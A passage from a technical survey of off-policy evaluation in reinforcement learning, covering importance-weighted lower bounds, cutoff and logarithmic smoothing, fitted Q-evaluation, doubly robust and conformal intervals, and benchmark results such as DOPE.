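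Hoeffding's margin is proportional to that maximum divided by √N. Part of the empirical Bernstein margin is proportional to the maximum divided by N, which shrinks faster as N grows, but not fast enough to offset such a large maximum. The two published bounds imply a maximum of about 1.5 billion, although the paper's text gives 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion.

Anderson's inequality avoids the problem because it depends on the largest weighted return in the sample instead of the largest possible one. It requires all trajectories to come from the same behaviour policy, and it tends to be loose when there is no long tail.

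Thomas and colleagues' own bound, 0.154, comes from cutting off the tail:

1. Fix a cutoff c without looking at the trajectories used for the bound.
2. Replace every weighted return above c with c. No value goes up, so the true mean of the cut values cannot exceed the target policy's expected return.
3. Apply the empirical Bernstein inequality to the cut values, which all lie between 0 and c. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is below their true mean.
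4. Use the same number as the lower bound on the expected return, which is at least as large as that mean.

Cutting off weights biases the estimate downward, which cannot invalidate a lower bound. The user does not need to estimate the size of this bias or know the largest possible weight. The bound also allows trajectories from several behaviour policies, each with its own cutoff.

A low cutoff c discards evidence of good performance, while a high one widens the margin. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose c, which is 5,000 trajectories in mountain car. From the mean and variance of this sample, they predict the bound at each possible c and choose the c with the highest prediction. They then compute the actual bound from the other 95,000 trajectories. If they used the same trajectories for both steps, the search could favour a cutoff that happened to suit them, and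 the theorem would no longer apply. The best cutoff for mountain car was around 100. At that value, the margin between the sample mean of 0.191 and the bound is 0.037, of which only 0.009 depends on the range.

The method also requires returns of at least zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) handles negative rewards by shifting and rescaling the returns using a known lower limit, computing the bound, and converting it back. Without this step, a user who trimmed extreme negative values would raise the average and could certify a bad policy.

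### The advertising study

For their advertising task, Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that Adobe had trained on visitor data from a Fortune 50 company's website. At each step, the policy took 31 numbers describing a user as input and chose an advertisement. Users rarely clicked, so most trajectories had a return of zero. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086.

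With 2 million logged trajectories, the 95 per cent lower bound was 0.077, which certified an improvement but was barely above the old policy's average. Thomas and colleagues remark that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. With 5 million trajectories, the bound was 0.0803. Hoeffding's inequality never gave a bound above −22, even with 20 million trajectories.

Running the new policy directly would have required much less data. If clicks are roughly independent, about 34,000 users of the new policy are enough to show, using the empirical Bernstein inequality, that it beats the old one. That is a sixtieth of the 2 million.

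Thomas and colleagues then ran the new policy in the simulator for a million trajectories and added these to the 5 million logged ones. The bound rose only to 0.081 (the paper prints 0.81, evidently a slip). By the same rough calculation, the million direct runs alone would have supported a bound of about 0.085, because pooling mixed them with five times as many logged trajectories, which are noisier. A developer who expects to have direct runs can therefore get a higher bound by planning to use them alone.

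### Upper bounds and rare harms

A claim that harm is low needs an upper bound. Cutting off large weights does not give one directly, because the values above the cutoff might be the harmful ones. Applying the method to 1 − R, where the return R is the rate of harm, solves this. 1 − R is the rate of harmless behaviour, which also lies between 0 and 1, and a lower bound of 0.93 on its expected value means that the expected harm is at most 0.07.

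This is always valid, but it is inefficient when harm is rare. Almost every logged case is then harmless, so the estimate includes nearly all of the weights and varies with them even if no harm occurs. A direct estimate of harm includes only the weights of the few harmful cases, but deriving an upper bound from it requires knowing the largest possible weight.

*Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) measured the difference for routers, which are policies that choose a language model to answer each request. The goal was to certify that a given share of requests would stay within a cost budget. The log came from RouterBench, a collection of 36,481 prompts and five models. The old policy chose among the models at random, so no weight was larger than 5. The table gives the log size at which an empirical Bernstein bound certified one of 32 candidate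 routers nine times out of ten.

| Share of requests within budget | Bound on overruns | Bound on requests within budget |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 95% | 1,900 | 26,700 |
| 99% | 8,600 | More than 300,000 |

The choice of which quantity to bound can determine which policy a company deploys. With the same 3,640 logged requests, bounding the overruns allowed the deployment of a router with an average quality score of 0.607. Bounding the requests within budget almost always gave an inconclusive result, so a fallback router with a score of 0.305 stayed in use. A company that stored weighted totals only for requests within budget can still compute the better bound if it also kept the sum of all the weights and the sum of their squares.

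In a simplified version of the problem, Bourigault and Bourigault prove that the necessary log size grows in proportion to the largest weight. On RouterBench, raising that weight from 5 to 25 increased the log size needed for the 95 per cent claim from 1,900 to 8,600. These results concern one decision per request. For a sequence of T decisions, the largest weight can be C^T, so bounding the harm directly quickly becomes impractical as T grows, and cutting off the weights of harmless episodes may be the only option.

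### Self-normalised weights

A common way to stabilise the estimate is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

self-normalised estimate = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The self-normalized estimate always lies between the smallest and largest logged returns, however extreme the weights are. But it is biased, and Metelli and colleagues bound the bias by the square root of (mean squared weight − 1)/N. The bias can be severe when overlap is poor. If one episode has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that episode's return. Unlike the bias from a cutoff, this bias can be upward or downward, so a valid lower bound has to correct for it.

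Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) derived such a bound for single decisions in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*. They simulate new actions from the behaviour policy in the logged situations to measure how much the estimate changes when one action changes. They subtract a margin based on this measurement, multiply the result by a factor of at most 1 to correct the bias, and subtract a second margin because the logged situations are themselves a sample. The proof assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, as in a classification task.

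In a synthetic test with 10,000 logged decisions, the effective sample size was 655. Kuzborskij and colleagues' bound was below the true value in all 100 repetitions at each δ, and for δ up to 0.1 it was considerably tighter than the three others they derived for comparison. One of these, based on the same kind of variance argument as Metelli and colleagues' bound, was vacuous even with 20,000 decisions. Another method, empirical likelihood, gave much tighter bounds, but its guarantee holds only as the sample size goes to infinity. At small δ, its bounds exceeded the true value more often than δ allows.

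On two of their eight real datasets, which had about 5,600 and 6,400 examples, every bound was vacuous at δ = 0.01, so they raised δ to 0.05 to get usable results. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but someone issuing a certificate would have to fix δ before seeing the bounds.

### Smoothed weights and large action sets

Cutting off weights treats 101 and 10,000 alike if c is 100. Smoothing shrinks large weights gradually. Some methods add a constant to the behaviour policy's probability in the denominator, and others raise that probability to a power below 1. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, place these methods and the cutoff in one family and look for the member with the tightest bound. This led them to replace each weighted return X with

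ln(1 + λX) / λ

where λ is a small positive number chosen in advance. With λ = 0.01, a weighted return of 1 hardly changes, 100 becomes 69 and 10,000 becomes 462.

A short argument shows why this gives a valid bound. If the expected return is ρ, the average of 1 + λX is 1 + λρ, which is at most e^(λρ). Over N independent episodes, the product of these terms therefore has an average of at most e^(Nλρ). The terms are positive, so by Markov's inequality the product exceeds that value divided by δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by Nλ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

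ρ ≥ average of ln(1 + λX)/λ − ln(1/δ)/(λN)

The product resembles the gambler's money in the betting intervals for direct runs. The argument does not require an upper limit on X or a separate variance estimate. It also holds for whole episodes, although Sakhi and colleagues present and test the method for single decisions.

One experiment used a decision problem built from kropt, a dataset of chess endgames. The table gives the gap between each bound and the true value as a fraction of the true value, so 1 means the bound is vacuous.

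| Bound | 256 decisions | 2,048 decisions | 16,384 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised (Kuzborskij and colleagues) | 1.000 | 0.649 | 0.257 |
| Cutoff with empirical Bernstein | 0.917 | 0.441 | 0.138 |
| Constant added to the denominator | 0.373 | 0.171 | 0.041 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.362 | 0.159 | 0.035 |

Most of the improvement over the older cutoff bound comes from a better inequality. When Sakhi and colleagues applied their own inequality to cut-off weights, the distance was 0.364 with 256 decisions and 0.049 with 16,384. Logarithmic smoothing also gave the tightest bound across about 500 further scenarios on 11 datasets.

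Weights can also be so heavy-tailed that their mean square is infinite, for example when the target policy is much noisier than the behaviour policy. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) covers this case for single decisions. Its theory assumes only that the weighted reward raised to some power between 1 and 2 has a bounded average. If the target policy's standard deviation is 1.5 times the behaviour policy's, this holds for powers below 1.8.

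Recommendation systems can have so many possible actions that the weights are extreme after a single decision. If the behaviour policy picks uniformly at random among a million products and the target policy is deterministic, the weight is a million on the rare occasions when their choices match and zero otherwise. In the doctoral thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) uses smoothing to reduce the variance, but finds that the main obstacle to learning a good policy is the difficulty of optimising the weighted objective. On datasets with up to a million actions, simpler objectives related to ordinary likelihood training consistently produced better policies than sophisticated estimates of the return did. Those simpler objectives do not certify the policy's performance, so a developer could train the policy with one of them and test it with importance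 weights on separate data.

### When the overlap is tiny

Suppose again that the behaviour policy chooses at random between two actions for 20 steps and that the target policy is deterministic. The one logged trajectory in a million that matches has a weight of 2^20, or 1,048,576. If the target policy is also perfect, every match has a return of 1. If k trajectories match, the cutoff method's lower bound at δ = 0.05 is

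(c / N) × (k − 2.7√k − 8.6)

This is positive only if k is at least 22, whatever the cutoff. The log would need about 23 million trajectories before the method could be expected to certify a return above zero, and about 62 million to certify a return of 0.5. With a million trajectories and the best λ, logarithmic smoothing certifies a return of about 0.02 from a single match.

For the half-cheetah with Δ/σ = 0.1, a cutoff of 100 makes the variance manageable but removes almost all of the return from the estimate. Even with unlimited data and a perfect policy, the certified return would be below 0.001. Keeping about half of the true return would require a cutoff of around 10^13, and the range-dependent part of the margin would then take about 10^15 episodes to fall to 0.1. Metelli and colleagues' bound, which applies no cutoff, would take about 10^29 episodes to reach the same margin.

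## Tighter intervals from learned value functions and models

Importance weighting needs logged episodes that match the new policy from start to finish, and long episodes rarely do. But the log may still contain each individual step that the new policy would take. Several methods learn from these steps separately and then calculate what the steps imply for a whole episode.

Suppose a cart passes 20 junctions per shift and each delivery is worth 0.05. A left turn leads to a delivery with probability 0.8, and a right turn with probability 0.4. The old policy turns left or right at random and the new one always turns left, so the new policy's expected return is 20 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.80. Only about one logged shift in a million consists of 20 left turns, but 100 shifts contain about 1,000 left turns. If 80 per cent of those led to a delivery, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 76 per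 cent on the true rate, which certifies an expected return of at least 0.76 for the new policy.

This calculation assumes that a left turn is equally likely to earn a reward whatever the cart did earlier. Suppose that left turns drain the battery, which runs out after 15 of them. The new policy's expected return is then only 0.60. The old policy makes more than 15 left turns in only about one shift in 170, so the log would look almost the same and the cart would still get its certificate of 0.76. The calculation relies on the Markov property, which holds if the recorded situation contains everything about the past that affects the future. Importance weighting does not need this property, as Jiang and Xie note.

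### Four ways to use single steps

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) learns a function Q(s, a), the expected return after action a in situation s if the target policy makes all later decisions. This function satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ Q(s′, π) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, π) is the average of Q over the actions that the target policy might take in s′. FQE starts with an arbitrary guess for Q and computes r + γQ(s′, π) for every logged step. It then trains a network to predict these numbers from s and a, and repeats with the new network as the guess. If the first guess for the cart is zero, FQE estimates the value of a left turn as 0.04 after one round, 0.08 after two and 0.80 after 20. FQE does not use the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

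Density-ratio methods keep the idea of weighting but give each step its own weight:

expected return = T × average over logged steps of [ ratio(s, a) × r ]

T is the number of steps in an episode. The ratio is the share of the target policy's steps that involve situation s and action a, divided by the share of logged steps that do. For the cart, it is 2 for left turns and 0 for right turns, while whole-episode weights reach 2^20. Usually nobody knows how often the target policy would reach each situation, so the ratio has to be learned too. DICE (distribution correction estimation) methods train a network to find ratios consistent with the logged transitions between situations. Errors in the learned ratios bias the estimate, as Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) point out in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*.

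A third option is to learn a model of the environment from the log and run the target policy in it. The estimate is the average simulated return. *Bootstrapping with Models* derives a limit on its bias:

bias ≤ 2 × (largest possible return) × √(2 × KL)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's episodes differ from real ones under the target policy. If the success rate of left turns is 78 per cent in the model instead of 80, the estimate for the cart is wrong by 0.02, but the formula's bound on the bias is 0.44. In practice, this bound is too loose to subtract from an estimate.

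Doubly robust estimation starts from a learned Q and uses importance weights to correct its errors:

estimate = Q̂(s₁, π) + Σ γ^(t−1) w_t [ r_t + γ Q̂(s_(t+1), π) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

The hat marks a learned function, and w_t is the importance weight of the actions up to step t. In the earlier example of a cart with a single junction, left turns return 0.8 on average and right turns 0.3, and the new policy turns left nine times in ten. If Q̂ underestimates the return of left turns by 0.1, the first term is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Left-turn shifts make up half the log and have a weight of 1.8, so the correction averages ½ × 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is the correct 0.75.

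The weights in this formula are still products over the episode, so they can still become very large, but they multiply prediction errors instead of whole returns. Kallus and Uehara's double reinforcement learning avoids the products by replacing the weights with density ratios. With unlimited data, its estimate is correct if either the ratios or Q̂ is correct.

### When a small error is possible

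A network's function class is the set of functions it can represent. One natural requirement is realizability, meaning that the class contains the target policy's true Q. In ordinary prediction problems, realizability would be enough for learning to succeed with plenty of data. But Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that FQE can diverge even with a realizable class, unlimited data and perfect training.

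For example, suppose two situations are equally common in the log and every step leads to the second one. All rewards are zero, so the true values are too. The class has one parameter θ and assigns the value θ to the first situation and 2θ to the second, so θ = 0 is exactly right. From any other starting value of θ, the training target is 2γθ in both situations. No function in the class fits this target exactly, and the closest fit changes the parameter to 1.2γθ. With γ = 0.95, the estimate grows by 14 per cent in every round.

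Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, applied to any function Q in the class, gives a function that is also in the class. A larger network does not necessarily help, because although it may contain the true Q where a smaller one did not, it also contains more functions whose updates must stay inside the class.

Data support, or coverage, is the remaining condition. Let C be the largest density ratio between the target policy's steps and the log's. For a close relative of FQE, Jiang and Xie show that if the class F is complete and C is finite, the error from n logged steps is at most about

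[ V_max / (1 − γ) ] × √( C ln(|F|/δ) / n )

where V_max is the largest possible return and |F| is the number of functions in the class. C has replaced the exponential C^T that appears with whole-episode weights. For the two half-cheetah policies whose mean squared weight was 10^26 over an episode, it is 1.06 for one step. C also depends on how far apart the two policies' situations drift, which nobody can calculate from the policies alone.

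Network size matters again here, but for the value network rather than the policy. Suppose the value network has a million 32-bit weights, returns lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99. Even with perfect coverage, and ignoring the formula's omitted constant factor, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require about 22 trillion logged steps. Measuring complexity more finely than by counting functions can lower that number, but this theorem alone is far from enough to give a usable finite-sample guarantee for a deep value network.

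Coverage can be easier to achieve when the function class is simple. If Q is a weighted sum of known features, those features only have to vary in the log along the directions that matter for the target policy. The error can then be small even when C is infinite.

Without completeness, this weaker kind of coverage is not enough. Suppose a cart leaves a depot and enters an aisle, where it stays and earns an unknown reward at every step. The log contains only departures, which earn nothing. The class assigns θ to the aisle and γθ to the depot, so it contains the true values whatever the reward is. The log also covers the class's only feature. But the reward cannot be estimated from departures, however many are logged. Amortila, Jiang and Xie published this kind of two-state example in 2020 as a simplified version of a lower bound by Wang, Foster and Kakade. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with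 Differentiable Function Approximators* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the original as showing that realizability without completeness can require exponentially many samples.

A finite C does not help in general, although Zhang and colleagues treat it as an exception to that lower bound. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) later proved, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that evaluating a policy can take a number of samples exponential in the episode length even when the class is realizable and C is small. One alternative to completeness is a second class that contains the true density ratio. The resulting methods have to solve a minimax problem, which is harder than the regressions in FQE.

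### From an estimate to an interval

An interval has to account for sampling error in the log and for error caused by the function class, but bootstrapping measures only the sampling error. The procedure in *Bootstrapping with Models* draws episodes from the log at random, with replacement, until it has a new log of the same size. It estimates the return from that log and repeats this 2,000 times. The 100th lowest estimate is the 95 per cent lower bound. The probability that the true return falls below this bound approaches 5 per cent as the log grows, but no theorem limits it for a finite log.

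On a mountain-car task with 100 decisions per episode, bootstrapping a learned model or a doubly robust estimate gave tighter bounds than bootstrapping importance-weighted returns, unless the logs were too small. Over 400 repetitions, both methods' error rates were far below 5 per cent, except with logs of two episodes. In a second task, where a point had to move around cliffs, the experimenters deliberately fitted a model of the wrong form, and its bound settled well below the true return however much data they added. This error was safe, but another wrong model's bound could just as easily settle above the true return.

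The doubly robust version avoids that permanent bias because its weights correct the model. But in small logs it is biased towards the old policy's return, so if the old policy is better, the new policy's lower bound can be too high. This is harmless if the user only wants to know whether the new policy beats the old one, because the bound is still usually below the old policy's return.

Zhang and colleagues prove that bootstrapping FQE gives correct intervals in the limit of infinite data for a broad family of smooth function classes, which they say includes neural networks. The bootstrap must resample whole episodes, because resampling single steps can give wrong intervals even in that limit. The proof assumes completeness and a unique best set of parameters. Ordinary networks violate the uniqueness assumption, because swapping two hidden neurons changes the weights but not the output.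 Zhang and colleagues also derive a finite-sample bound, but it contains a constant that they cannot determine without further assumptions, so a user cannot compute a certificate from it.

Feng and colleagues do get a finite-sample interval. For any candidate Q, they compute the residual of each logged step, r + γQ(s′, π) − Q(s, a). Residuals of the true Q average zero. Squaring them would not isolate the candidate's errors, because chance variation in the outcomes also makes the squares large. Feng and colleagues instead multiply the residuals of pairs of steps:

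L(Q) = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j R_i K(x_i, x_j) R_j

R_i is the residual of step i, and the kernel K is large when two steps involve similar situations and actions. Chance errors in different steps tend to cancel, while systematic errors add up. With probability at least 1 − δ, L for the true Q is below a threshold that shrinks as the log grows. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest return among all functions in the class whose L is below this threshold.

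This interval is valid if the class contains the true Q. It does not require completeness, and poor coverage widens it but does not invalidate it. In the depot example, every θ has a residual of zero, so the interval correctly includes every return that the class allows.

Two other methods combine value functions with density ratios. CoinDICE, by Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), slightly reweights the logged steps in every statistically plausible way and reports the lowest and highest resulting estimates. Its coverage approaches its stated level as the log grows, and the theory adds a further margin for finite logs. Jiang and Huang's minimax value interval, also from 2020, is valid if either the class of value functions or the class of density ratios is correct, and its width reflects how wrong the other is. Feng and colleagues note that it does not account for randomness in the log, so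 it is not a confidence interval by itself.

Conformal prediction gives an interval for the return of the next episode rather than for the policy's expected return. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) reweights the logged returns to match the target policy and cuts off the tails. If the weights are exact, the interval contains the next return with the chosen probability for any log size. If the weights are estimated, the guarantee weakens by their average error. The interval does not shrink to a point with more data, because returns vary from episode to episode.

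Foffano and colleagues' method uses averages of whole-episode weights, so long episodes remain a problem. In an inventory task, both policies mixed random orders with the best ones. When the new policy ordered at random 65 per cent of the time and the old one 40 per cent, the largest possible episode weight was about 16,000 over 20 steps and 270 million over 40. Over 20 steps, the method reached its target of 90 per cent coverage with narrower intervals than an earlier conformal method needed. Over 40 steps, the conformal intervals kept their coverage better than a bootstrap method, which did so only when the two policies were almost the same.

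### What auxiliary data add

Episodes generated by a learned model are cheap, but the model may be wrong. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, use such episodes to narrow an interval while correcting the model's errors. Their estimator for the expected return, DR-PPI, is

average synthetic return + average of (weighted logged return − synthetic return from the same start)

SureSim corrects simulated robot trials in a similar way, but it compares them with real runs of the policy. DR-PPI has only the log, so it uses importance weights in place of those runs. Mandyam and colleagues fit a model on half the log, compute the correction on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of this average, and its coverage approaches 95 per cent as the log grows.

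They compared methods on an inventory simulator, a sepsis simulator, a simulated half-cheetah robot, and hospital records of potassium treatment. The table gives the widths of 95 per cent intervals, with an asterisk where the interval does not contain the true value.

| Task | True value | Importance weighting | Synthetic data without correction | Doubly robust with deep Q | DR-PPI | DR-PPI's measured coverage |
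|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −428.51 | 1,982 | 50* | 2,744 | 1,918 | 96% |
| Sepsis | −0.56 | 1.48 | 0.007* | 1.23 | 1.19 | 96% |
| Half-cheetah | 1,975.75 | 272 | 142* | 5.5 × 10^31 | 282 | 96% |
| Hospital records | 0.746 | 1.09 | 0.007* | 7.6 × 10^21 | 1.19 | 98% |

Adding synthetic episodes without a correction produced the narrowest intervals, but all of them were wrong. The doubly robust intervals became extremely wide where the deep Q-network failed to learn. DR-PPI's intervals were 20 per cent narrower than those from importance weighting for sepsis, 3 per cent narrower for inventory, and slightly wider for the other two. On the hospital records, DR-PPI's interval was wider than the value it was estimating.

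The coverage figures come from 50 repetitions, or 25 for the half-cheetah. A method that covers the true value in 24 of 25 repetitions could have a real coverage as low as 80 per cent. Mandyam and colleagues also cut off very large weights, and their theory does not account for the resulting bias. They advise using whichever of DR-PPI and importance weighting gives the narrower interval, which breaks the rule against choosing a bound after seeing the data.

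CP-Gen, their other method, estimates the expected return from one particular starting situation. Its intervals covered the true value in 92 to 98 per cent of repetitions across the four tasks, and on the half-cheetah they were much narrower than those from Foffano and colleagues' method (40 against 190). Its finite-sample theorem subtracts an error term from the guaranteed coverage. This term grows exponentially with the number of measurements that describe a situation, which is 17 for the half-cheetah. If the method pools episodes within a radius of 0.1, part of the term is of the order of 10^27/√n, so the theorem guarantees nothing for any realistic log. Another limitation is that the theorem concerns differences between individual real and synthetic returns. A range that contains 95 per cent of these differences need not contain their average, for example if 2 per cent of real episodes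 end in a failure with a very low return.

| Method | What the interval covers | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped model | Expected return | In the limit | The model class contains the real environment |
| Bootstrapped doubly robust | Expected return | In the limit | Known action probabilities |
| Bootstrapped FQE | Expected return | In the limit | Completeness and unique parameters |
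| Kernel Bellman | Expected return | Finite samples | The class contains the true Q |
| CoinDICE | Expected return | In the limit, or finite samples with an extra margin | The classes contain the true Q and density ratio |
| Minimax value interval | Expected return | None for sampling error | One of the two classes is correct |
| Conformal prediction | The next episode's return | Finite samples, less the error in the weights | Accurate episode weights |
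| CP-Gen | Expected return from one start | Finite samples, less an error term | Smooth policies and environment |
| DR-PPI | Expected return | In the limit | Known action probabilities |

### Are the intervals narrower only because they assume more?

Feng and colleagues' experiments support this suspicion. Their intervals became tighter when they described Q with fewer features, but they warn that this also makes the function class more likely to exclude the true Q. Their threshold formula implies that, with a discount factor of 0.95 and δ = 0.1, ruling out a function that is wrong everywhere by the full range of possible returns would take about 2 million logged steps from the data alone, even with rewards centred on zero. Their standard experiments used 1,000 or 2,000 steps, so most of the narrowing must have come from restrictions on the class.

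Mandyam and colleagues bootstrapped a learned Q-function to estimate the return from one starting state. The resulting intervals were 521 wide for inventory, 0.02 for sepsis and 60 for the half-cheetah, and all three missed the true value.

But a true assumption is legitimate information. When there are few enough situations and actions to list in a table, the table can represent every possible Q, so realizability and completeness hold automatically. Completeness also holds for some environments with known linear structure. Jiang and Xie show that if engineers know the real environment is one of a limited set of candidates, they can build an approximately complete class from that set without making it much larger. Ignoring the structure in these cases wastes data, as in the example of the 20 junctions.

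Importance weighting also requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which a hospital, for instance, does not have for its doctors. On the inventory task, where the behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091, Mandyam and colleagues found that coverage began to drop when the estimated probabilities were off by 0.01. FQE and the kernel method avoid this problem because they do not use these probabilities.

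Users can check some of the structural assumptions. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, writes that completeness can rarely be checked in practice, but proposes a test that can reveal a poor linear class. The test fits value functions on part of the data and measures their Bellman residuals on the rest. If the residuals grow with episode length, the class is too simple. For environment models, *Bootstrapping with Models* suggests measuring prediction error on held-out data, reweighted towards the target policy's actions.

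An estimate can pass a residual test and still be wrong. In the depot example, every candidate has a residual of zero on the log, including those with the wrong reward for the aisle. Steier therefore adds a coverage check and advises against deployment when coverage is poor. That check would still miss the cart's dying battery if the log did not record battery charge, because the many left turns in the log would make coverage look good. Importance weighting would certify almost nothing from the same 100 shifts.

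## How offline evaluation performs on deep policies in benchmarks

Researchers cannot work out from theory how large the error of a particular value network or environment model will be, so they measure it in simulators, where they can also run the target policy to find its true return.

### How a benchmark scores an estimator

A benchmark task consists of a log, a set of target policies and each policy's true return, which is hidden from the estimator. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, the standard benchmark for deep policies. It has 10 to 96 policies per task. Most are snapshots from different stages of training, so their quality varies widely. Fu and colleagues ran each policy for at least 1,000 episodes to find its true return.

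DOPE uses three scores:

- Absolute error is the distance between the estimated and the true return, averaged over the policies.
- Rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true returns. It is 1 if the orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
- Regret@k is the true return of the best policy minus that of the best policy among the k with the highest estimates. With k = 1, it is the cost of deploying the estimator's favourite.

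Suppose a warehouse owner has three cart policies, A, B and C, and two estimators to judge them with.

| | A | B | C | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | | | |
| Estimator X | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimator Y | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.08 | −1 | 0.20 |

Estimator X ranks the three carts perfectly, but its estimates are all above the owner's threshold of 0.70, even for the cart that delivers only half its parcels. Adding 0.30 to every estimate doesn't change the ranking, but it invalidates any claim about whether a cart meets a threshold. Estimator Y's estimates are much closer to the true values, but they would still lead the owner to deploy the worst cart.

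Neither estimator comes with a margin of error. A valid lower bound requires subtracting a margin large enough to cover any overestimate in all but a share δ of repeated logs, and the bound is tight only if that margin is small. Rank correlation does not measure how large the margin must be.

### The studies of 2019 to 2021

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) compared 33 estimators in eight environments. The environments ranged from small graphs with episodes of a few steps to Enduro, an Atari racing game with 1,000-step episodes and screen images as input. They measured each true return with 10,000 runs, repeated every experiment ten times, and counted how often each estimator's error was within 10 per cent of the best estimator's.

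No estimator won consistently. MAGIC, which blends a doubly robust estimate with a learned value function, was at or near the top most often, in 30.0 per cent of cases. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) reached 23.7 per cent and was the best choice when data were scarce. The recommended importance-weighting method reached 4.7 per cent. Voloshin and colleagues found that every method did worse on long episodes, and that value functions did worse when the function class was too rich or too simple. Hybrids such as MAGIC did best when the recorded state left out relevant information.

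Those tasks all had a few discrete actions. DOPE instead uses simulated robots with continuous motor commands, under two sets of conditions. In the easier set, RL Unplugged, the logs come from whole training runs, so they include good and bad behaviour, and Fu and colleagues trained the target policies on those same logs. In the harder set, D4RL, the logs come from sources such as human demonstrations or a single mediocre policy, and the target policies were trained separately.

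The table gives results for nine RL Unplugged tasks. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so with 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.995, the largest possible return is about 199.

| Estimator | Median error | Median rank correlation | Error, humanoid | Rank correlation, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts one variable at a time | 9.7 | 0.90 | 21.0 | 0.90 |
| FQE, distributional | 12.7 | 0.69 | 32.4 | 0.74 |
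| Doubly robust | 24.6 | 0.55 | 53.6 | −0.03 |
| FQE, squared loss | 27.9 | 0.70 | 56.3 | −0.02 |
| Model that predicts all variables at once | 30.1 | 0.64 | 30.1 | 0.35 |
| Density ratios (DICE) | 31.4 | −0.11 | 31.4 | −0.10 |
| Importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 | 27.9 | 0.91 |
| Density ratios (variational power method) | 46.2 | 0.01 | 35.3 | 0.36 |

Learned models and FQE clearly beat the weighting methods overall, although two versions of the same method could differ by a factor of three. Importance sampling usually ranked the policies no better than chance, but on the running humanoid, which has 21 action dimensions, it ranked them as well as the best model did. One possible reason is that self-normalised weights concentrate on the few logged episodes that most resemble the target policy. The returns of those episodes can rank policies correctly even when the effective sample size is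 far too small for a bound.

When the two leading methods did badly, they also erred in different ways. The best model gave all the policies similar values, while distributional FQE severely overestimated poor policies, the error that makes a lower bound invalid.

Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.25 on D4RL and 0.69 on RL Unplugged. On D4RL, FQE with squared loss had the lowest error and regret, while importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked policies better. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, every method had large errors, and only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero. Results for the same robot also varied considerably with the choice of log.

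DOPE's policies are unusually hard to evaluate with importance sampling. Some are deterministic, so Fu and colleagues had to add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to compute the weights. With so little noise, a logged action 0.1 away from the policy's choice has a probability density about 10^21 times lower than the choice. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used target policies with more random actions, and step-wise importance sampling and doubly robust estimation were more accurate there than in DOPE.

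Density ratios were meant to avoid the explosion of whole-episode weights. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2021) tested two such methods, DualDICE and GradientDICE, on simulated MuJoCo robots and Atari games. It also tested a new method, SR-DICE, which first learns what the target policy will encounter and then derives the ratios from that. The baseline used the behaviour policy's return as the estimate.

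On the robots, the target and behaviour policies were the same trained network with different amounts of noise added. With 500,000 logged steps and similar noise levels, the baseline often beat every estimator. With 50,000 steps and a much noisier behaviour policy, an ordinary value network did best on every robot. The older ratio methods performed poorly even when the two policies were identical, where averaging the logged rewards would have been enough. On Atari, with a million logged steps per game, the older ratio methods diverged. SR-DICE and the value networks gave stable estimates, but the baseline was more accurate than any of them on most games.

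That baseline can have a low error without providing any evidence that the target policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. When the two policies are close, their returns are usually similar, so repeating the behaviour policy's return gives a small error.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

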